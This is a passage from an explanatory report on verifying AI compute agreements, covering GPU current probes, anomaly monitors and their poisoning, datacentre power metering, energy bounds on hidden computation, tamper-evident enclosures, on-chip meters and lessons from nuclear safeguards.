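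They then recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four ways. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99% of the training. The remaining disguise updates only a small set of added parameters and surrounds the updates with inference, and the classifier caught between 48% and 88% of it. Adding a rule that detects the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, depending on the model and the disguise.

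This probe can't enforce an energy cap, because it doesn't respond to steady current or to changes slower than 34 cycles a second. A verifier that wanted to know both the kind of work and the energy used would also need an ordinary power meter. The results also come from a single GPU.

### Checking the current against declared work

A classifier trained on known disguises may fail on a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoids this by testing whether the GPU is doing what the operator declared, rather than whether it is training. The verifier records the GPU doing each kind of permitted work, and a model learns what those recordings look like. Later recordings that differ enough raise an alarm, so the verifier doesn't have to predict how an operator might hide training.

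Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current with a similar coil, again on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, either openly or with one of five disguises, such as alternating it with declared inference. The model scores each five-second window by how unusual it is, and the monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

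The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training. In a continuous test, Kimpson scored 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson counted 47 episodes as detected because an alarm was already on when they began.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the GPU ran inference for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but half an hour is too short a test to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour. A data center with thousands of GPUs would need a far lower rate.

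An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone was training a model. The monitor sounded an alarm almost continuously when the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it flagged a training run that discarded every update. The verifier would have to investigate, much as nuclear inspectors do when they find an anomaly. The method therefore suits an agreement that requires the operator to declare every kind of work. It would work poorly for a cloud company whose customers can run whatever they like.

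Kimpson tested one small model, with 168 million parameters. The coil didn't measure the current that the card draws through its PCIe slot. The disguises didn't include the one that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble, and none was tuned to evade this monitor.

### How a bad recording hides training

The recordings of permitted work, called the reference, are the weak point of this method, because the verifier has to make them on the operator's GPU. One part of the reference is used to train the model on declared work, and the other is used to set the threshold above which a window counts as unusual.

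If both parts leave out a kind of declared work, the monitor raises false alarms when the GPU does that work. When Kimpson left out idle time and prompt reading, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU spent idle. Such a monitor would be useless, but the verifier would know at once that something was wrong.

A silent failure is worse, and an operator can cause one by secretly training while the verifier makes the reference recording. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in the second part of the reference scored above it. That part had 340 windows, so about 17 scored above the threshold. If the operator slips in 18 windows of training, they get the highest scores because they look the least like declared work, and they take up the whole 5%. The threshold then rises into the range of the training scores.

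After this change, the monitor caught none of the hidden training that most resembled declared work. The higher threshold also reduced false alarms, so the monitor appeared to the verifier to be working perfectly.

If the first part of the reference contains training, the monitor fails silently in a different way, because its model learns that training is normal. When full training made up 7% of that part, the monitor flagged none of a separate full-training run.

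A monitor can also fail silently by accident. When the data used to set the threshold included idle time but the training data did not, the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms.

The verifier can test for these failures by running some training openly and checking that the monitor flags it. In the accidental case, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of open training, so a single test would expose the problem. But after the operator's 18 windows of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of open training while missing the best-hidden run. The test therefore has to use training as hard to detect as what an operator might hide.

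Kimpson also recommends that the verifier witness the recording and spread it over several days. A reference from a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. An inspector would have to be sure of what the GPU was doing throughout the recording, which is hard to establish from the current alone, so signed evidence of which software was running would help.

### Meters for a building or a power grid

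Fitting a probe to every GPU would be expensive, so a verifier might prefer one meter on the supply to a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates how well this could work. When many GPUs train one model, they calculate and then exchange results in step, about once a second. The building's power rises and falls with that cycle, whereas inference for many users has no common rhythm.

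The cycle's speed drifts as GPUs heat up or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from passive sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes. In simulated readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A meter that reported once a second would miss most of the cycle, and so would the sideband readings in the OCP design, which a controller can rely on only once a second.

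Seven of the eight tested ways of hiding training failed to defeat the method. The eighth, extreme variation in the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Small-scale experiments suggest that an operator would also need 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model this way.

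There are two important reservations. All the power readings were synthetic, and the operator controls everything behind the meter. A large enough battery between the GPUs and the meter could smooth out the cycle completely, but it wouldn't reduce the total energy, so it wouldn't help the operator evade an energy cap.

Meters further out can help find GPUs that the verifier doesn't know about, which no probe can do. Parshall looked for undeclared sites on the US power grid. A site with 16 H100s would use about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households, and would run day and night. The power entering a branch of the grid should equal the total of the meters below it plus small losses, so any remainder suggests an unmetered load. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used this kind of accounting to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut annual theft by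 more than 80%.

Inspectors could do the same arithmetic inside a data center. If the building's meter showed 26 kilowatts more than the declared racks, cooling and losses could explain, they would have a reason to look for an undeclared rack. Small sites hidden behind a large factory's meter are much harder to find this way, and Parshall estimates how many physical inspections they would require.

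### Why energy does not fix the amount of computation

Even a perfect meter measures energy, not computation, and the operator has considerable control over how much energy each operation uses. A reading of 1,000 joules could correspond to 500 trillion operations at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or to twice as many at 1 picojoule each.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much computation this uncertainty could hide. They assume that the verifier has a perfect meter and has confirmed that the declared work really ran. The argument has four steps:

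1. **Total energy.** The energy used equals the declared operations times their cost, plus the hidden operations times their cost, plus overhead such as the power an idle chip draws.
2. **The highest honest total.** The verifier can't object to any total that honest work could have produced. It must therefore allow for the highest plausible cost per declared operation and the highest plausible overhead.
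3. **Spare energy.** If the declared work and the overhead actually cost less than that, the operator can spend the difference on hidden operations without exceeding the highest honest total.
4. **Spare time.** The hidden work also has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free on the GPU.

The first three steps give an energy limit:

hidden operations ≤ (range of cost per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost per hidden operation

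The fourth gives a time limit, and the smaller of the two limits applies. β is that smaller limit divided by the number of operations the machine could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format. It is the most hidden computation that the power record can't exclude, as a share of the machine's declared capacity.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the quantities in this formula on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. For declared operations they used the range given earlier, 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and the cheapest hidden operations cost 0.51. The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts, enough to pay for hidden work equal to 0.26 of the machine's capacity. The worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42% of that capacity:

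energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit = (1 − 0.42) × 2 ≈ 1.16

The 2 appears because hidden work could use a number format in which the chip calculates twice as fast. This is also why β can exceed 1. At a β of 1.16, a verifier using the meter can't rule out that the machine did more hidden operations than it could have done in total in its declared format.

This is an upper bound that assumes every uncertainty favors the operator at once. To test how much work could be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used almost the same energy. One job did only the declared work, and the other also did hidden work. The largest amount of hidden work that still passed the energy test was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true limit for these GPUs lies between 0.41 and 1.16. An operator could therefore use the equivalent of two idle machines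 in every five without the energy total revealing it.

These figures come from one GPU model and its built-in energy counter, not an external meter. An external meter would add uncertainty from cooling and power conversion, so β would be larger. But the calculation uses only total energy, and the pattern of power draw over time might still reveal that someone was training, even if it didn't show how much.

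### Why the meter needs a trusted clock reading

The verifier can lower β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues added these one at a time:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The energy used and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also, what the declared work should cost, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
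| Also, that hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two AI calculations the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| Also, that the GPU was active throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold card | 0.059 |

At the bottom of the table, the meter is a fairly strong check, since the operator could hide less than 6% of the machine's capacity. But the last two rows rest on assumptions about the operator's behavior. Of the steps the verifier carries out itself, rerunning the declared job reduces β the most, from 1.16 to 0.34.

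That step depends on the GPU's clock speed. A chip generally needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. If the voltage can vary by 10% either way, the cost of an operation can vary by a factor of

(1.1 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 1.5

A verifier that reran the job at a different clock speed would get the wrong energy use, and a power meter can't show which speed the operator used. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that without a trusted clock reading, β would stay at about 1, so rerunning the job would barely help the verifier. The table's figures of 0.34, 0.071 and 0.059 all require this reading. The verifier also needs to know where in the GPU's memory system the data was, although the location had little effect in their tests.

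Three sources for the clock speed have been proposed, but none is ready for use. The GPU could attest its own clock readings, the data center could lock its GPUs to one speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions.

The first of these is authenticated telemetry, so the two remedies complement each other. With a signed clock reading, the verifier could work out how much computation a given amount of energy could support. The meter would provide an energy total that the operator couldn't forge, and a way to check whether the GPU's signed power readings were plausible. A trusted reading of the overhead would also lower the final bound from 0.059 to 0.030.

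### Tests that make the GPU prove it is free

A verifier without trusted telemetry could still give the GPU a task and time its answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes four such tests, designed for a verifier that trusts neither the GPU nor its server. Hidden work needs spare time and memory on the GPU, and each test shows whether anything besides the assigned task is using them.

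Three of the tests keep the GPU calculating. The first makes it search for numbers that solve a random puzzle, which occupies many of its cores and much of its memory bandwidth. The second makes it do a long chain of calculations, each depending on the one before. The third makes it multiply large matrices, which occupies the same circuits as most AI work. Running a language model at the same time delayed the answers in all three tests. The tests also use a lot of power and slow down legitimate work.

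The fourth test checks the GPU's memory. The verifier fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes with random data, which the operator can't compress. It then sends a fresh random number at unpredictable moments and asks for a result that depends on both that number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe connection. The transfer added more than 350 milliseconds, a delay that Monfared and colleagues could easily detect.

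The memory test uses little power but takes up most of the GPU's memory. It suits a promise to leave a GPU idle much better than a promise to use it only for inference, because a GPU serving a large model would have no room for the test's random data.

Monfared and colleagues don't claim that their tests are cryptographic proof, and they didn't measure rates of false alarms or missed violations. Relay is also a serious problem, because the tests can distinguish GPU models but not two GPUs of the same model. An operator could send the challenge to a spare H100 while the monitored one did something else. A power meter on the monitored GPU might catch this, because its power draw wouldn't change as expected when the challenge arrived.

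## The case for sealing the hardware or moving the check onto the chip

Secured sessions protect a reading on the wire, and an outside meter avoids the wire, but both leave the operator free to open the server. If the GPUs, the circuits that measure their current, the sideband link and the BMC were all sealed in one box, nobody could install an interposer without breaking the seal. A seal would also help H100-generation cards that may never get secured sessions, because the link itself wouldn't have to change. It would protect the sensing circuit too, which cryptography can't do because a GPU signs whatever number that circuit produces.

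The other physical remedy is to put the check inside the GPU chip, either in its circuits or in manufacturer-signed firmware. The chip could then check its readings without first sending them to a separate controller, and an operator would need laboratory equipment to alter the checking circuits.

### What a seal has to surround

A sealed server chassis would close off four of the seven places where an operator could interfere: the sensing circuit, the link, the GPU's bus address and the baseboard. The other three are the GPU's firmware, the BMC and the report to the verifier. An operator may be able to attack these without touching the chassis, so the BMC would still need attested firmware and a key for signing its reports.

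The seal has to cover everything from the sensor to the first device that authenticates the reading. On an unsecured link that device is the BMC, so it has to be inside the seal. If the GPU and the BMC had a secured session, each could have its own smaller enclosure, and the wires between them could run outside.

Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries around a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack and an entire data center. A chip-sized enclosure can be added early in the supply chain, and an attacker would need very fine tools to work inside it, but it would leave out any power-sensing circuit on the board. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit one particular chip. But breaking into one gives access to many GPUs, and a bigger surface has more room for flaws. For a governance controller in the BMC, the chassis is probably the smallest practical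 boundary, since it often already holds both the BMC and the GPUs.

### Showing a break-in or responding to it

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, define a tamper-evident measure as one that lets an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. A numbered seal across the lid of a server is a simple example. A tamper-responsive enclosure itself detects a break-in and responds, for example by erasing the keys inside.

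One way to detect a break-in is to run a fine conductor back and forth through the enclosure's walls and keep measuring its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. Another is to fill the enclosure with radio waves and monitor how they travel. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) reports that this second method detected needles less than a millimeter thick in an idealized enclosure, and detected probing of a running server during a ten-day test. Petrie and Aarne caution that the tests used only metal probes.

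Erasing the keys stops the device from signing anything, so the verifier finds out when the signatures stop, but the GPU can still compute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the response can also disable the GPU permanently by blowing microscopic fuses on it. The detection system is separate from the processor that checks the rules, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. Building such fuses into a chip takes years, but Petrie and Aarne think existing designs could be fitted with capacitors that destroy the chip with a voltage surge.

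A third type of enclosure uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), which here derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure's walls. Damage to the walls alters these variations, so the device can no longer produce its key. A PUF needs no battery, whereas active sensing needs one to guard an unplugged server. However, producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so designers would probably combine a PUF with active sensing.

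| Enclosure | Result of a break-in | Operator it is suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Marks that an inspector can find | One that wants to cheat without being caught |
| PUF | The device can't produce its key or sign readings | Mainly one that wants to cheat without being caught |
| Tamper-responsive, erasing keys | Signed readings stop | One that wants to cheat without being caught, or to steal the key |
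| Tamper-responsive, disabling the GPU | The GPU stops working | One that is willing to break the rules openly |

The right-hand column follows from Petrie and Aarne's analysis of threats. They expect a company evading domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because of the risk of whistleblowers, and to tamper with only a few devices. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, is one of the larger known cases. A state secretly violating a treaty might use hundreds of specialists and, if it helped design the enclosure, could plant a weakness in it. Both the company and the state would still want to avoid leaving evidence.

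A state that has decided to abandon a treaty openly won't be deterred by seals that only reveal tampering. It could assign thousands of experts to develop a method for removing the controls from one GPU after another. Only an enclosure that disables the GPU when someone tampers with it offers much protection against that, and even this may not be enough. The best commercial enclosures protect small security processors made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

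Tamper evidence is therefore enough for a governance controller that only reports readings, but a controller that must also keep a GPU within a power limit, whatever the operator later decides, needs the more drastic kind of tamper protection.

### Cooling and repair

Existing highest-grade enclosures protect processors far smaller and cooler than a GPU. An NVIDIA B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to leave the enclosure. In an air-cooled server, an attacker could insert a probe through the air outlets. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering them with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path and whose shape a radio sensor can monitor. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, or the coolant could circulate inside and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall.

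Repairs are a harder problem, because technicians need to open the box and an operator could use a repair as cover for tampering. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones, so at most about 363 were hardware faults. Spread over 2,000 eight-GPU servers, the rate is

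363 ÷ 2,000 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 1.2 faults per server per year

A sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about 11 faults a year at the same rate. Fewer than that should require anyone to open a box, since a restart clears some faults and others occur in equipment outside the servers. A large data center would still need repairs far too often to send an inspector to each one.

The operator could avoid some repairs by putting spare GPUs inside each enclosure and leaving failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this to work better in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's systems, where chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between others. Spares cost money, though, and don't help if a fan or shared power supply fails. The alternative is a repair procedure that the verifier can check afterwards, for example with cameras, an inventory of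 parts and a new seal.

False alarms are another drawback, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a low rate per chip could disrupt a cluster of thousands. If each sealed server had a false alarm once in 1,000 years, a figure chosen for illustration, a cluster the size of Meta's would have two a year. If the enclosure only breaks an electronic seal, someone has to investigate twice a year. If it destroys all eight GPUs in the server, and each costs $30,000, the operator loses $240,000 of working hardware each time. This is a good reason to start with tamper evidence unless a treaty depends on enforcement.

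### Putting the check inside the GPU

An agent on the GPU chip would make a bus interposer much less useful. The agent could read the chip's own sensors, check whether the GPU had broken a rule, and sign the result before anything left the chip. A BMC, or an interposer in front of it, could then block the result but not change it. The proposal to replace the BMC in existing servers would matter less, since the BMC would only pass on messages.

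Existing GPUs have processors that could run such an agent. According to Petrie and Aarne, each NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small cores that handle jobs such as security and chip management, and some of these cores can access everything in the GPU. NVIDIA could put the agent there with a signed firmware update. Secure boot would stop the operator from replacing the update, and rollback protection would stop them from reinstalling an older version without the agent.

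The agent could also count arithmetic operations directly, so the verifier wouldn't have to infer computation from energy use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that on-chip checks offer the most transparency of the six verification approaches it compares, because with the other five the verifier has to infer from outside what the chip is doing.

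Several weaknesses would remain:

- **Sensors outside the chip.** If a circuit on the board measures the current, the agent gets the same false power reading as the BMC would. O'Gara and colleagues make the general point that a security module's output can't be trusted if its input is corrupt, however well the module works.
- **Firmware flaws.** A mistake in the agent or in the secure-boot code could let the operator change every reading at once. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.
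- **The power supply.** On a chip without suitable defenses, a carefully timed disturbance to the supply voltage can make a signature check pass when it should fail. The operator controls the supply.
- **The manufacturer.** An on-chip agent requires the verifier to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Between rival states, that may be as hard as trusting the operator.

Baker and colleagues regard these security problems as severe and unsolved. They note that AI chips lack a section dedicated entirely to security, which the experts they interviewed recommended. They also note that chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed first. Nobody can repair a flaw in a chip's permanent circuits or read-only memory after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

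They therefore see a strong case for separate monitoring devices, which engineers can keep simple, design for security and replace cheaply. To trust these devices, the verifier would rely on a trusted supply chain, tamper-evident enclosures and inspections of a random sample. The enclosures bring back the cooling and repair problems only if they also have to surround the GPU. A network tap or current probe in its own small box generates little heat.

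### Three ways to meter computation on a chip

Ansari compares three designs for counting a chip's operations, and they differ mainly in where the security is.

The first design, by James Petrie, spreads it across the chip. Each of about 10,000 small blocks controls a piece of circuitry that the GPU needs, and stops it when an authorized allowance of computation runs out. A block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them together need at most

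10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks to get the whole chip back. But the blocks are exposed across the chip with no common barrier around them, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add defenses against voltage disturbances and against attackers who work out secrets from a block's power use.

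The guarantee-processor design relies for security on a separate processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the GPU. One barrier is easier to strengthen than 10,000 blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. The GPU may slow down if all its traffic has to pass through the guarantee processor, and Ansari found no published measurement of how much.

The cheapest design reuses counters that GPUs already have. The H100 counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its data links, and engineers use these totals to diagnose slow programs. Ansari judges this design the weakest against an adversary, because the counters are accessible through firmware and were not designed to resist tampering. O'Gara and colleagues add that users can reset them. An operator who reached a daily limit could reset the counter and continue.

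A governance meter would have to keep its total even when the power went off. O'Gara and colleagues write that permanent memory is too slow, and wears out too quickly, to record every operation. They suggest saving the total about once an hour and adding a small capacitor with enough energy to save it once more if the power fails. Without the capacitor, the chip could round the total up each time it started, so cutting the power would use up some of the operator's allowance.

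Ansari recommends the existing counters for near-term domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for treaties. This division is sensible, but it doesn't account for a company that owns its GPUs and wants to exceed a domestic limit. For such a company, resettable counters would be little better than a written declaration.

### How much protection is enough

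No enclosure or chip can resist every attacker, so Ansari asks how much a successful attack should cost. Commercial operators would mostly look for software flaws, while well-funded non-state groups could also physically tamper with some chips. Protection against both has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. State laboratories can cut into a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. Ansari considers a weakness planted during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it would affect a whole production run.

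Ansari argues that the right standard for states is tamper evidence. A state may be able to defeat the protection on its own chips, but doing so should leave evidence that someone can find later. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections and measurements that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, use the same standard.

Inspectors can find evidence of tampering only if the hardware preserves it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates checking chips for tampering as easy "if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with". Existing GPU servers generally aren't tamper-evident, because they are designed for technicians to open. The standard also depends on frequent enough inspections and on consequences for whoever broke the seal.

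### How nuclear inspectors trust an instrument in someone else's plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the same basic problem as a governance controller's verifier. The agency depends on readings from equipment inside a plant whose operator might want to falsify them, and its inspectors are absent most of the time.

*Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12* (Baldwin, 2016) lists five requirements for trusting an unattended instrument that measures spent nuclear fuel. The instrument must be secure and must sign all its output data. Its inputs may also need signatures. Someone must control its surroundings, and experts must look for vulnerabilities in the complete system before anyone relies on it.

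Suppose inspectors want to monitor a route along which an operator moves spent fuel. They could apply these requirements as follows:

1. Before installation, specialists try to defeat the whole system, including its cables and seals.
2. Inspectors install a radiation detector and put its electronics in a sealed, tamper-indicating cabinet. The cable from the detector runs through conduit that would show signs of cutting or drilling.
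3. The electronics sign each reading as they record it. A camera watches the area, so that nobody can move the detector or put shielding in front of it unnoticed.
4. The system sends its data to the inspectors or stores them until the next visit.
5. At the visit, an inspector examines the seals, cabinet and conduit, checks the signatures, and compares the readings with the operator's declaration of what moved and when.

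The seals and signatures depend on each other. The operator could feed a false signal into unsealed electronics and get a genuine signature on it, or alter unsigned data after they left the cabinet. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) states that authentication "implies tamper-indicating functions" because inspectors must be able to recognize falsified data. The equipment also has to run without failure while inspectors are away, which might be for three months.

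The IAEA's surveillance cameras follow this pattern. The agency describes them as having tamper-indicating housings and batteries that keep them running for long periods if they lose outside power. The cameras either send their data to the agency over a secure connection or store them for an inspector to review on site. In *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, Coram, Hymel and colleagues warn that an adversary who could change or insert messages during remote transmission might prevent inspectors from validating the operator's declarations. They also describe key management as a challenge in itself.

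In a GPU server, the current-sensing circuit corresponds to the detector, the sideband link to the cable, and the BMC to the electronics in the cabinet. A BMC that signs its reports but reads the GPU over an exposed I2C bus is like a sealed cabinet with an unprotected cable. Nuclear practice would require either conduit around the link or a signature nearer the sensor. For the same reason, when inspectors have to share an operator's instrument, designers try to copy and sign its signal as close to the sensor as possible.

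A nuclear safeguards detector, however, is separate from the process it monitors, so the operator rarely needs to touch it. A GPU does the computing as well as supplying the readings, and the operator has to cool, repair and eventually replace it. Verifier-owned meters are therefore closer to nuclear practice than a sealed GPU server is.

Sealing AI servers would also take many more seals than the IAEA uses. In an older count, the IAEA reported more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras worldwide. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, enough for roughly 190,000 to 250,000 eight-GPU servers. Sealing whole racks or rooms would require fewer seals, and a verifier might be able to replace data centers' existing security cameras with tamper-evident ones. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking a building's design during construction, as the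 IAEA does, to rule out hidden rooms full of undeclared GPUs.

Ansari acknowledges further limits to the analogy. Chips aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't find them. The IAEA works with the consent of the countries it inspects and can't shut down a facility. The nuclear regime also took decades to build.

### How long each option would take

Petrie and Aarne published these estimates in April 2025:

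| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Develop a tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators | 1 to 3 years |
| Deploy a complete system by retrofit or firmware update, if integration is straightforward | 2 to 4 years |
| Add new hardware to all leading accelerator designs | 1 to 4 years |
| Wait for the new designs to displace older chips in frontier AI development | A further 2.7 to 3.9 years |

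The last two rows add up to the 3.7 to 7.9 years given earlier for integrated hardware. Ansari gives a similar range for on-chip mechanisms, with 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread enough, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Ansari takes these figures from an earlier report that Aarne co-wrote, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

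Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest data-center construction projects. Integrated hardware will almost certainly miss that date. Even by their most optimistic estimate, a chipmaker that started work in December 2026 would need until late 2027 to add the hardware to its designs, and every GPU sold in the meantime would lack it. This is why O'Gara and colleagues consider retrofits especially valuable.

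A tamper-evident enclosure is the quickest hardware option. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras would take 2 to 10 person-years, which would cost little compared with a single large data center. They recommend that outside experts then try to defeat the enclosure, since people have reportedly defeated some of the older seals used in arms control.

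## Whether a signed reading is a true reading

A valid signature proves that a device with a particular key signed a particular number. A verifier also needs the number to be true and to come from the intended GPU. Supporters of authenticated telemetry and supporters of outside meters largely agree about what cryptography does for messages in transit. They disagree about how much can go wrong with the circuit that produces the number and with the choice of GPU that reports it.

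### What happens before the signature

A GPU signs a power reading only after a converter has measured the voltage across a resistor and firmware has scaled the result. If an operator alters the measurement circuit so that the signal arrives at 35% of its true strength, a GPU drawing 700 watts calculates 245 watts, and its unmodified firmware signs that number. The BMC receives the reading in a secured session with a correct tag and counter value, so it has no basis for rejecting the false value.

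Attestation wouldn't reveal a resistor change that alters the GPU's readings. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, explains that the GPU derives the key that signs attestation reports from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. Different firmware would therefore produce a different key, but a different resistor on the circuit board would not. Linux Plumbers Conference's *SPDM & Device Attestation* lists the attacks that attestation is meant to repel as replacement, interception and changes to firmware, which do not include altered sensing.

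Hobbyists have altered power sensing on graphics cards to make them exceed their power limits, as Yang, Adámek and Armour mention in *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023). The trick works because the firmware uses the same reading to enforce the limit. If a governance controller ordered the GPU in the example to stay below 200 watts, the firmware would let it draw

200 W ÷ 0.35 ≈ 571 W

before slowing it down. One alteration would therefore defeat both the monitoring and the enforcement.

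Whether an operator could do this to a data-center GPU depends on where the sensing circuit is. Yang and colleagues took several cards apart and studied photographs of others. They found that most NVIDIA cards since the Kepler generation of 2012 have the resistors and current-monitoring chips on the circuit board, outside the GPU chip. The board they show in detail is from a gaming card, but power readings from the A100 data-center GPU they tested had the kind of error that a slightly inaccurate resistor would cause, so data-center modules probably sense power in the same way. An operator could reach the circuit by taking the module out of the server, but might ruin a very expensive part.

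### Power is the weakest of the four readings

A signature leaves a different gap for each kind of reading, even if the GPU's firmware is genuine:

| Reading | Where the value comes from | What could still mislead the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A circuit on the board | Someone has altered the circuit |
| Temperature | Mostly sensors inside the chip and its memory | Unusual cooling has changed the true temperature |
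| Utilization | A count kept by the GPU | A program was running but did little work |
| Identity | A secret key inside the chip | The GPU with that key is somewhere else |

An interposer on a plain link can falsify all of these and keep them consistent. An altered sensing circuit changes only the power reading and any energy total the GPU derives from it. If the GPU also signs its temperature, the two readings will disagree. By Abera and Chen's equation, the 455 hidden watts would make the GPU about 18 °C warmer than its reported power could explain. To hide this, the operator would have to make the GPU cooler, perhaps with colder air or liquid, and a trustworthy coolant sensor would reveal that.

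A GPU's power reading can also be compared with its activity counters, which can be very precise. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combined two readings from a GB200, the share of time its matrix circuits were busy and its clock speed, to estimate how much of its computing capacity was in use. In a 3,000-second test, sampling every 30 seconds instead of every second gave an uncertainty of less than ±0.22 percentage points. A GPU that signed those counters could hardly report 245 watts alongside nearly full matrix activity without raising suspicion.

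Signing several readings makes an altered power circuit much easier to detect, although signing the power reading alone does not help. This is a good argument for authentication, and it has little to do with protecting readings in transit.

### How accurate an honest sensor is

An unaltered circuit also gives a slightly wrong number. Yang and colleagues tested the built-in power readings of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations, the latest being Hopper. For about 20 of them, they could also put a meter between the power supply and the card and record the meter's output 5,000 times a second.

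NVIDIA claimed in its documentation at the time that readings were accurate to within 5 watts at any power level. In the tests, the error grew in proportion to the power, usually up to about 5%, which is 35 watts at 700 watts. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to the resistors, whose true resistance varies slightly from one to the next. They found no pattern by model or manufacturer.

The researchers also found that the A100 and H100 updated their "instant" power reading every 100 milliseconds but averaged power over only 25 of those milliseconds, so three-quarters of the GPU's activity went unmeasured. When an A100 ran the same program over and over, its readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which moments the sensor caught. The GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with a CPU, measured only 20 milliseconds in every 100, and its "instant" GPU reading also included the CPU's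 power.

For short programs, these gaps caused large errors. When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary workloads once each and trusted the readings, the energy totals were wrong by 39% on average. Repeating each workload and varying its timing reduced this to 4.9%, close to the error of the sensors. A daily energy total covers so many samples that the gaps should mostly average out, unless the workload is synchronized with the sensor's sampling. An operator might try to do this to get a low reading without altering anything. It would be difficult, because the sampling begins when the GPU starts up and users can't control or synchronize with it.

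These measurements are now three years old, and newer drivers and GPUs offer better options. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies mainly on the GPU's cumulative energy counter, because a power reading averaged over one second can't resolve short bursts of work. The counter's accuracy is unclear. Kimpson and colleagues found that NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for it on the A100, so they used the 5% figure that the company documents for power readings on much older GPUs.

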